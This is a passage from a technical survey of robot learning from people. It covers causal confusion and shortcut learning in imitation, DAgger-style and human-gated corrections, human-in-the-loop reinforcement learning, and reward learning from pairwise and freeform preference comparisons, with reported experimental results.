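De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they trained two policies on the same demonstrations, one of which also saw the demonstrator's previous action. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. The policy that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the other policy's performance, or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrator's actions in unseen demonstrations better than the other policy but earned less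 reward when it played.

Driving data shows the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues' *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent positions, in a realistic video game. The policy with the record predicted the demonstrations better, so a team selecting by prediction error would have chosen it. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and had almost twice as many collisions, though the collision figures varied widely.

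An agent trained to copy people may learn to rely on its previous action, because people's actions change slowly. A robot that acts 50 times a second can predict most actions almost perfectly by repeating the last one, and it will be wrong mainly when it needs to do something different. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this the copycat problem. It also describes an "inertia" problem, in which a driving policy that is given its own speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Something similar may explain why Cowling's robot arm hardly ever started moving after training on recordings with long pauses. The paper describes causal confusion as an unsolved hazard, since each case has so far needed its own fix or costly questions to the expert.

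Hiding the misleading cue works if someone knows what it is. De Haan and colleagues proposed a way to find it automatically. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. The method needs inputs that are separated into meaningful factors. It also needs the policy to act in the environment, because when two cues always occur together, the demonstrations alone cannot show which one is the cause. The tests used cues that the researchers had planted.

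### Shortcuts in general robot policies

Large models trained on many robots and tasks have the same weakness, usually called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. In a simulated copy of one project's setting, they instructed three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appeared only in a different project's recordings.

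Xing and colleagues blame the way the pool is put together. Each project recorded a narrow range of tasks in its own setting, and the settings hardly overlap. The background therefore reveals which project a picture came from, and so which tasks are likely, without any need to read the instruction. For two equally large sets of recordings with no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, they measure how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

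4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, measured in bits. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each set, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third.

Xing and colleagues also produced the problem on a real arm with π0, a predecessor of π0.5. They trained it further on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task filmed from a second viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, π0 succeeded in only 20% of attempts and often did the task it had learned from that viewpoint. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, eliminated the shortcut and raised success to 75%. Using software instead to generate each scene from the other viewpoint raised success from 20% to 55% without new recordings.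 This was a small experiment with two viewpoints, and they have not tried either remedy on the full pool.

Extra variety can reduce success if each task is recorded under different conditions. In simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten but giving each task its own viewpoint reduced success in new combinations to zero. Lin and colleagues advise recording in as many places as possible, but their advice came from policies trained on one task at a time. A team training one policy for several tasks should record each task in many of the same places, so that the policy can't identify the task from the place.

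Newer models still learn shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested GR00T-N1.6, a robot model from Nvidia, by rearranging familiar scenes so that objects' colours no longer matched their positions as they had in training. The model moved towards the right target every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time when it named a colour, where guessing would have scored 50%. It had learned to respond to the word "red" with a particular movement, such as moving down, wherever the red object was.

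The underlying vision-language model matters as well as the training data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) compared policies built on different vision-language models and trained on the same dataset, and found that some were much more prone to visual shortcuts than others. The shortcut-prone policies often succeed in familiar scenes, so a team would have to test unfamiliar combinations of scene and instruction to find out whether its policy is one of them.

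## Correcting the agent while it works

Demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Corrections supply these examples because they come from situations the agent reached by itself.

### The DAgger loop

Most later work on corrections builds on DAgger, which Ross and colleagues describe as a loop:

1. The expert does the task, and the policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy does the task, and the software records every situation it reaches.
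3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those situations.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Suppose a driving policy drifts towards the verge on bends. The original demonstrations include no examples from the verge, but the first round of corrections adds examples of steering away from it. The next policy may steer too sharply and cross the centre line, and the following round then adds corrections for that mistake.

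To keep the cost of errors from growing with T², where T is the number of steps, the policy needs a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. These change whenever the policy changes, so the loop might seem to chase a moving target. Ross and colleagues prove that it catches up. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error rate in its own situations of at most

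ε + O(1/T),

where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the data from all rounds, and the second term shrinks as T grows. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks generally lack. The bound is also of little use if ε is large, which can happen when the expert relies on information that the policy does not receive.

Early policies make many mistakes that later ones won't, so labelling all those mistakes can waste effort. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert control a random share of steps at first and reduce that share each round. They found that giving the policy full control after the first round is simpler and often works best.

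### Why people take over instead of labelling

Step 3 is easy for a planning program but awkward for a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain that people need to feel the effects of their actions. When the policy is driving, the car does not respond to the person's steering. If control switches at random between the person and the policy, the car responds only some of the time, which feels like a delay. People may then overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when trying to steady an aircraft, and the recorded actions no longer show how they would really drive.

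In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, the person watches the policy drive and takes over when it gets into danger. They steer back to safety without interruption and then return control. HG-DAgger adds only the actions from these recoveries to the training data. The method works only if the person can recognise danger and react in time.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. Each policy started with 10,000 labelled actions and gained up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Measured by collisions and departures from the road, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the person controlled fewer of the steps. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay had spoiled the labels. In the final round, the human-gated policy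 needed so little correction that the person supplied fewer than 2,000 new labels.

The original guarantee does not directly apply, because the person no longer labels every situation the policy reaches, but the labels they do provide are probably better.

### Who decides when to step in

Human-gated correction requires someone to watch the robot all the time. Alternatively, the robot can ask for help. One way to detect when it needs help is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much their actions disagree, since they tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. It is hard to decide how much disagreement is too much. Kelly and colleagues recorded the disagreement whenever a person took over and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. They used this threshold to assess the finished policy, not to request help.

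*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases the robot's requests for help on both novelty and risk, and limits the total amount of human help. This could free the person to do other work between requests. But Kelly and colleagues warn that automatic switching can bring back the problems of partial control.

The robot could instead pause and offer a choice of actions, though the person's answer is less informative than a takeover. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes a system that uses the expected value of the answer to choose when to ask and which actions to offer. He notes that each answer provides little information and that the person must be able to picture the options easily.

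A preview of the robot's next movements can help the operator step in before a mistake happens. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that draws the policy's planned path in the real workspace. The preview covers 1.5 seconds of motion and updates every half second. The operator, not a model, judges whether the plan will go wrong. During a takeover, the headset keeps showing what the policy would do, so the operator can see when to hand back control.

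For each policy, the operator supervised five correction episodes, each of which could include several takeovers. Jiang and colleagues then trained the policy to favour the operator's movements over the plans they replaced. Across four tasks and three sizes of initial demonstration set, a diffusion policy succeeded in 70.3% of attempts, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without the preview. On three of the tasks, a vision-language-action model reached 76.9%, compared with 57.8%.

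Those comparisons changed both the way of collecting corrections and the way of training on them. Jiang and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment with the fewest demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each, the success rates were:

| Corrections | Trained to copy them | Trained to favour them over the policy's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
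| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

The preview made a clear difference only with the second kind of training. Copying a mixture of corrections did almost as well as the full method, with a simpler training objective. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why the same mixture worked so badly with the other objective.

The preview also made policies less likely to recover from errors they hadn't made. Corrections made after an error begin with a recovery, such as backing away from an object, and a policy that copies them may back away when nothing is wrong. In 120 successful episodes, policies that copied ordinary corrections made 214 unnecessary recoveries, compared with 21 for policies that copied previewed corrections.

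Recoveries are still useful when the robot has made an error. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes RaC, a 2025 method for long tasks, as learning recovery directly from human corrections. If a team removed every recovery from its data, the robot would lack examples of what to do after an error, which DAgger was meant to provide.

### What a takeover means

Suppose a robot is about to hit a bell from the side, and a person takes over and lifts the gripper above it. HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the lift, on the assumption that it was the right action. This is reasonable if the person chose well, but if they only pulled the gripper back to a safe place, the policy learns to retreat.

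Another interpretation is that the person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both actions for the same moment. They add a term to the policy's training loss,

β(s) × (|a − h| − |a − r|),

where a is the policy's current action, h is the human's, r is the rejected one, and the bars denote distance. Training lowers this term by moving a towards h and away from r.

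Suppose r is no upward movement and h is 1 cm upward. The part in brackets is 0 for a movement of 0.5 cm and −1 for a movement of either 1 cm or 2 cm, so the policy can move further than h in the same direction without a penalty. Copying with squared error would penalise a 2 cm movement as much as no movement at all. Such a comparison therefore depends less on the person choosing exactly the right action.

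The weight β(s) varies with the situation. Mo and colleagues train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward from each action, and compare its estimates for the human's action and the policy's current one. The target for β is 0.5 when the two estimates are equal and rises above 0.5 when the human's action has the higher estimate. In situations from the robot's own practice, where nobody stepped in, training pushes β towards zero, so the correction has little influence. The robot also receives a reward for finishing the task.

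They tested the method on a Franka arm with three tasks. The success rates without human help were:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| SiLRI, which adjusts how closely the policy imitates corrections | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues do not report the number of test attempts, so OHP-RL's small lead over SiLRI on the sandbag may be noise. In a more informative test, the operator only moved the robot to a safe area, without trying to advance the task. SiLRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. OHP-RL still needs a task reward. Without one, it pressed the bell successfully in only 34% of attempts.

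A takeover can also show how the person valued the situations leading up to it. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. They trained a value function, V, to assign higher values to situations that people seemed to prefer. The model gives the probability that a person prefers situation x to situation y as

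Φ((V(x) − V(y)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the assumed noise. They set σ to 0.1, so a difference of 0.1 in value means a probability of about 84%.

The method used comparisons from before and after a person took over from the robot. It ranked each moment before the takeover above the next, on the theory that people step in after the robot's behaviour has been getting worse. It also ranked each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the path the robot had planned.

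The comparisons from after the takeover were especially good for working out where the person wanted the object to go. Those from before it better predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18. Combining two value functions, one from each source, worked well for both purposes, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data. Assuming that the robot's performance declines steadily gave more accurate predictions than assuming that it first improves and then declines. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used these value functions to train a policy, so it is unknown whether they would reduce the need for corrections.

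The timing of a takeover also depends on the effort of stepping in. Bıyık describes a method called MILE, which models this directly. In simplified form, the probability of a takeover is

Φ(G − c),

where G is how much better the person expects their own action to be than the robot's, and c is the cost of intervening. If G is 1, the probability is 69% when c is 0.5 but only 16% when c is 2. A person who does nothing may approve of the robot's action or may simply find it not worth correcting. MILE treats inaction as a sign that the behaviour was acceptable, which is safe only if the person was really watching. Bıyık also criticises methods that give every takeover the same penalty, because they ignore what the person did next.

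### Corrections with reinforcement learning

A policy that only copies corrections has no direct way to improve on them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that instead uses corrections to help a robot learn by trial and error.

For each task, an operator first spends around five minutes controlling the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The examples train a classifier that recognises success from camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy on test data. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising. It receives a reward when the classifier detects success and, in grasping tasks, a small penalty for using the gripper unnecessarily.

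The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or seems about to fail. The system keeps two datasets, one for human demonstrations and one for the robot's practice. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice dataset. Each training batch draws equally from the two, so human examples remain common even after hours of practice.

A critic learns to predict the future reward from each action, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher predictions. Rewards count for slightly less the longer they take to arrive, which favours faster work. The policy can also learn to avoid human actions that lead to poor results.

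The comparison below is with HG-DAgger, which had the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts.

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
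| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL also reached 100% on the other individual tasks, while the imitation policies averaged 49.7%. Almost every task took 1 to 2.5 hours to train. After 100 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which could matter on a production line.

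Live corrections were essential for some tasks. Without them, even with 200 demonstrations, the robot succeeded in only 48% of attempts at the memory card task and none at the dashboard task. It learned to flip an object in a pan without corrections. The team also used none for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where a person could hardly step in halfway through.

These results come from controlled conditions. For several tasks the robot started with the part already in its gripper, and Luo, Xu and colleagues did not test unstructured environments or vary the starting conditions widely. Each task also needed its own training from scratch.

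### Faster training in 2026

The more recent *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aimed for the same reliability with less practice. Training started with 20 demonstrations of each of five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and routing two cables. The robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. In final tests of 60 attempts per task, it succeeded 91.7% to 100% of the time.

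A critic that receives a reward only at the end of the task is slow to learn which early moves are good. ReF-HIL therefore trains a separate critic on successful human experience and penalises the main critic if it values the recommended action in a successful human episode below the separate critic's estimate. The main critic's value can be higher. ReF-HIL also trains the main critic to give up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover, or one second of motion, lower values than the recommended action. The operator can mark a situation as beyond recovery, which teaches both critics to predict failure from there. Without this guidance from human experience, success on cable routing fell from 95.0% to 46.7%.

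In the same tests, HIL-SERL succeeded in 0% to 16.7% of attempts. When Mo and colleagues ran it on their own tasks, it pressed the bell in 98% of attempts but moved the sandbag in only 16%. These figures suggest that the success rates reported in 2024 are hard to reproduce on a new robot without considerable adjustment. They do not overturn the 2024 results, since the robots, tasks and training budgets were different, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

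Other teams apply the approach to large pretrained models. *Semantics-to-Contact* describes ConRFT, which combines behavioural cloning with a learned critic, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer vision-language-action models away from unsatisfactory motions.

### Disruption, uneven quality and speed

The main objections to corrections are that they interrupt the robot, vary in quality and do little to make it faster. Amin and colleagues raised the first two objections based on experience with their own robots.

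The disruption can be temporary. With HIL-SERL, takeovers became shorter and rarer until the robot needed none, but with HG-DAgger their frequency did not consistently fall. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise left them to explore. They warn against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because the critic then overestimates how well things are going. It may attribute the reward to the robot's mistake rather than to the person's correction. Someone still has to supervise the training even when takeovers are rare.

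Uneven quality does the most harm when the policy has to keep copying people. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this on cable routing with ReF-HIL, which normally limits the robot to actions similar to people's but lets it choose freely among them. When they added a constant penalty for departing from the recommended action, the robot reached only 45% success after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. Each version had a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Limiting the robot to actions similar to people's can also hurt performance. On a gear-assembly task, removing that limit raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the average episode length.

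The objection about speed mostly holds when a policy learns by copying corrections. HG-DAgger policies did not get faster during training. HIL-SERL policies averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies, but the speedup came from the reward and the robot's own practice.

All of this evidence comes from short tasks. The slowest HIL-SERL policy took 13.6 seconds on average, while the laundry robot has 200 seconds to fold a garment. Luo, Xu and colleagues joined three separately trained policies with scripted movements to assemble a whole shelf. They are unsure whether the method would work on much longer tasks, and Mo and colleagues found that learning became harder as tasks got longer.

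## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

A person has to be able to control an agent to correct it, but a team can also train an agent using only people's judgements of which of two attempts is better. For example, most people can tell which of two attempts by a simulated one-legged robot looks more like a backflip, even though nobody could steer the robot through one.

### From choices to a reward

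The standard procedure comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017):

1. The policy attempts the task, and the software records its trajectories.
2. The software cuts short clips from the trajectories and shows a person two of them.
3. The person picks the better clip or calls them equal. If the person cannot compare them, the software discards the pair.
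4. A reward model trains on all the choices so far.
5. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the predicted reward, and its new attempts supply new clips.

The reward model gives a number to every step, although the person judged only whole clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores, connects the two. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in each clip, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

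P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

The prediction depends only on the gap between the sums. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game.

The reward model trains to minimise

−Σ ln P(the clip the person chose), summed over all the comparisons.

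Suppose the model predicts total rewards of 3 and 2 for two clips. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the second, which leads to a larger adjustment in training. Either way, training raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip relative to those in the other. One choice cannot show which moment of a clip mattered, but the same movement appears in many clips, and its predicted reward rises if people tend to choose the clips that contain it.

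People sometimes press the wrong button when one clip is obviously better. Under the formula alone, such a slip would be almost impossible, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. With that change, the predicted chance that a person chooses the better clip is 84% for a gap of 2 and never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the real score from the agent and used it only to measure the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds. Each comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds on average.

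People made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. They did less well on the games, though most improved substantially and some matched ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

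Training on human comparisons sometimes worked better than training on the game's score. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm.

The backflip task had no built-in score, so members of the team compared 900 pairs of clips, which took them less than an hour. From these comparisons, the simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the car in the game Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic instead of passing it from about 1,300.

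People have to keep comparing clips while the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies repeated endlessly.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. Those figures depend on the agent being able to practise cheaply in simulation.

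### Marking moments in a simulated household

Comparing clips is hard when every attempt is different. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) worked with an agent in a simulated 3D home. People could ask it to do anything they liked, such as put a tissue roll in the bathtub or say what colour something was. Two five-minute sessions could have different rooms, requests and conversations, so asking which was better made little sense.

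The team asked raters to watch one session at a time and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The team treated each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same session. A progress mark meant that the later moment was preferable to the earlier one, and a mistake mark meant the reverse. The team ignored pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

They then trained a model with the Bradley-Terry formula to give every moment a value, U. The reward for a step is the change in value,

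r = U(next moment) − U(this moment).

If U rises from 1.0 to 1.8 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, the agent earns 0.8. If it then drops the roll and U returns to 1.0, it loses 0.8. The agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll, provided the model gives the same situation the same value each time.

The agent had already learned by behavioural cloning from recordings of two people playing together. For reinforcement learning, the software rebuilt the room from a recorded session and replayed the instructions from that session while the agent acted freely. The instructions could not change in response to the agent, so the agent could not learn to ask a question and use the answer.

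In live sessions, people judged 89% of the trained agent's interactions successful, which was about 93% of the success rate for human players in the same role. The agent also succeeded more often and worked faster than the one trained by cloning alone. Another agent, trained on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but badly with people's real requests. This is some evidence that the human marks captured things the programmed rewards missed.

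This took far more labour than the Atari games. Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, or roughly 30,000 hours of recordings. The team warns that raters may judge only what is happening at that moment. If a task requires an action that usually looks like a mistake, such as emptying a full shelf to tidy it, the agent may learn to avoid that action.

### Making fewer labels suffice

Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the choices and generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. They showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. If the models give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, a person's answer should be more informative than if all three give it an 80% chance. This method did worse than random selection on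 some tasks. They considered it a crude substitute for calculating how useful each answer would be.

Demonstrations can replace some of the early labels. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on both demonstrations and comparisons, and it beat an imitation-only agent on seven of nine games. The demonstrations trained the agent before it started practising and also supplied extra comparisons, on the assumption that a person's clip was always better than the agent's (survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, 2019). Those comparisons required no labelling time, but the assumption fails when the agent plays better than the person, and Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman play on two of the games.

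Without demonstrations, the first clips show an untrained agent twitching at random, so comparisons between them provide little information about the task. *PEBBLE* (2021) therefore has the agent practise before people compare any clips, rewarding it for reaching as many different situations as possible. It also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience each time the reward model changes, so old attempts remain useful for training.

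Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, saves a different kind of work. It removes the reward model and trains the policy on the choices themselves. The method takes the reward for an action to be

β ln(π(a | o) / π₀(a | o)),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy before this training began and β sets the scale. An action has a positive reward if the new policy is more likely to take it than the old one was. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy, and training makes the actions in the chosen trajectory more likely relative to those in the rejected one.

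DPO is common for language models, but it suits agents less well. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) points out that DPO assumes an action always has the same result and that the two trajectories being compared start from the same situation. A robot rarely meets either condition. If the cloth slips by chance during one attempt, people will prefer the other, and DPO will attribute that preference to the robot's actions.

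Their own method, SP3O, also works without a reward model but accepts short clips from different starting points and allows for chance. It asks several raters about each pair and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the reward gap from the share who prefer each clip. If 73% prefer clip 1, the gap is about 1, and the policy shifts towards the actions in clip 1 in proportion to that gap. In simulated robot control and a language-model task, SP3O beat DPO and two other methods in most settings, with a larger lead on longer tasks. However, each pair needs several answers, so doing without a reward model may increase labour costs.

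### What one overall choice hides

Suppose a robot has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one attempt, it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. A rater choosing the better attempt overall must weigh hygiene against success, but the recorded choice doesn't include the rater's reasons. Another rater may weigh them differently and choose the other attempt, which gives the reward model contradictory labels.

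Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* to argue for asking about each quality separately. Their annotators watch two complete attempts side by side, name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or plating, and say which attempt was better on each. If the attempts are equal on a quality, the software drops that label.

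A single reward model learns from all these answers. It is a vision-language model that receives images from the whole attempt and a question asking for the score on a named quality. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over every quality the annotator judged. Because the names are ordinary text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same quality. On the toast task, annotators used 41 different labels, which Torne and colleagues grouped into six topics.

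The method trains the policy on a separate score for each chosen quality. The reward model scores every recorded attempt, and the software rescales each score so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The policy, based on π0.5, learns to reproduce each attempt's actions given the instruction and those scores. A slow but hygienic attempt becomes an example of how to act when the prompt specifies low speed and high hygiene. After training, the team prompts the policy for high scores on every quality. The robot can then make new attempts for people to compare, and the cycle repeats.

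Torne and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with four tasks: setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts, and putting a cube in a chosen bowl. The success rates, from 20 attempts per method on each task, were:

| Training method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also copy the robot's successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
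| One overall choice per pair | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The average is 38 percentage points above the best alternative, which used only success labels, and 41 points above overall choices. For the version with overall choices in the table, annotators judged enough extra pairs to match the number of separate judgements, so the number of labels does not explain the difference. The exception was the shorts task, where judging the extra pairs would have cost too much.

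The bowl task exaggerates the method's advantage, because the robot learned which bowl to use from the separate scores, while the alternatives had no equivalent instruction. Without that task, the method's lead over copying successful attempts falls to about 33 points. The result for shorts, 11 successes against 6 for overall choices, could also be partly due to chance.

Annotators also had less freedom in these experiments than the name suggests. According to the paper's appendix, they wrote their own qualities only for the toast task and used lists drawn up in advance for the other three. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes the shorts task as freeform too. Most of the evidence therefore supports asking several questions about each pair, while the evidence for letting people invent the questions comes mainly from the toast task.

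Two simulated tasks help to explain the gain. In one, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but its demonstrations included fast examples only for the left-hand peg. The freeform policy combined "right peg" with "fast" and finished in about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for a policy trained on the same number of overall choices. In the other task, putting two objects away in order, the freeform policy succeeded 84% of the time and the overall-choice policy 79%, a difference within the margin of error. A policy trained on the average of the separate scores succeeded 18% of the time, but it also used a different training method.

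The four real tasks used 1,109 pairs of recordings in total. On the toast task, annotators made about 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, or five per pair. Each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall choice, because annotators could answer several questions from one viewing, so making five judgements on a pair takes about 2.7 times as long as making one overall choice. Someone also has to choose the scores to request from the finished policy, a step Torne and colleagues have not automated.

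### Saying what should change

In comparative language feedback, a person watches an attempt and says how it should change, for example "move more slowly" or "stay further from the glass". Such a phrase specifies both what to change and in which direction, whereas a choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information.

The software has to learn what the phrase means in terms of movement. Torne and colleagues describe work by Hirota and colleagues (2025) that trains a shared representation of phrases and trajectories and uses it to learn a reward. This method requires training data that links language to motion, and it still produces a single overall score. Freeform preferences require two recordings per judgement but keep the qualities separate. Torne and colleagues did not test the two approaches against each other.

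Another method turns the words into a program. In *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, 2026), large models interpret a person's free-form request and write code for a reward function with several stages. Across 116 requests, the resulting agents succeeded 87% of the time on average, and human satisfaction was 86%. The person doesn't have to compare pairs of clips, but code written by a model may omit requirements, just as an engineer's formula can.

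### What comparisons cannot identify

Even unlimited comparisons can leave the goal undetermined. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If every step is worth 2 points more, the robot gains 1 point per step, and the best policy is to avoid the destination and collect points forever. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices between clips of equal length under both rewards, because the extra points raise both clips' totals equally and leave the gap between them unchanged.

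*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen whenever attempts vary in length, as they do if a task ends on success. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by removing early endings from their tasks. If every attempt lasts equally long, an extra 2 points per step does not change which policy is best.

Perfectly consistent choices also don't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a risky action has an even chance of winning some points or losing 10, and a safe one always gives 0. Perfectly consistent people will prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 points or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 points on average in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Some inconsistency helps, because an 88% majority implies a larger gap in value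 than a 73% majority.

### Reward collected or good decisions

The formula above assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it, known as its partial return. Knox and colleagues argue that people care more about how good the decisions were. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, a car avoids a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because only the scraped car has lost points, though most people would presumably choose the second.

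Their alternative is regret, which adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the best return still possible from a situation. Take a robot five steps from its destination that loses 1 point per step, so that V(start) is −5. Two steps forward cost 2 points and leave V at −3, and the regret is 0. Two steps back also cost 2 points but leave V at −7, and the regret is 4. Partial return predicts an even split between these clips. With regret in the Bradley-Terry formula, 98% of people should choose the clip that moves forward.

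Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the rules of a game about a delivery van. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for a typical choice. Regret described the choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Both models produced nearly optimal policies when trained on all the choices, but regret did so more often when trained on fewer than about 100 choices.

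Assmus and colleagues object that a person may not know the best policy and so cannot measure how far an agent falls short of it. They assume instead that people add up the reward in the clip and then estimate how well the agent they are watching would do from there. Under this assumption, people would still prefer the robot that moves towards its destination, and raters need less knowledge to make the comparison.

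The models also treat luck differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the purchase rates well under partial return because of the prize, but under regret it is a bad decision whatever the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

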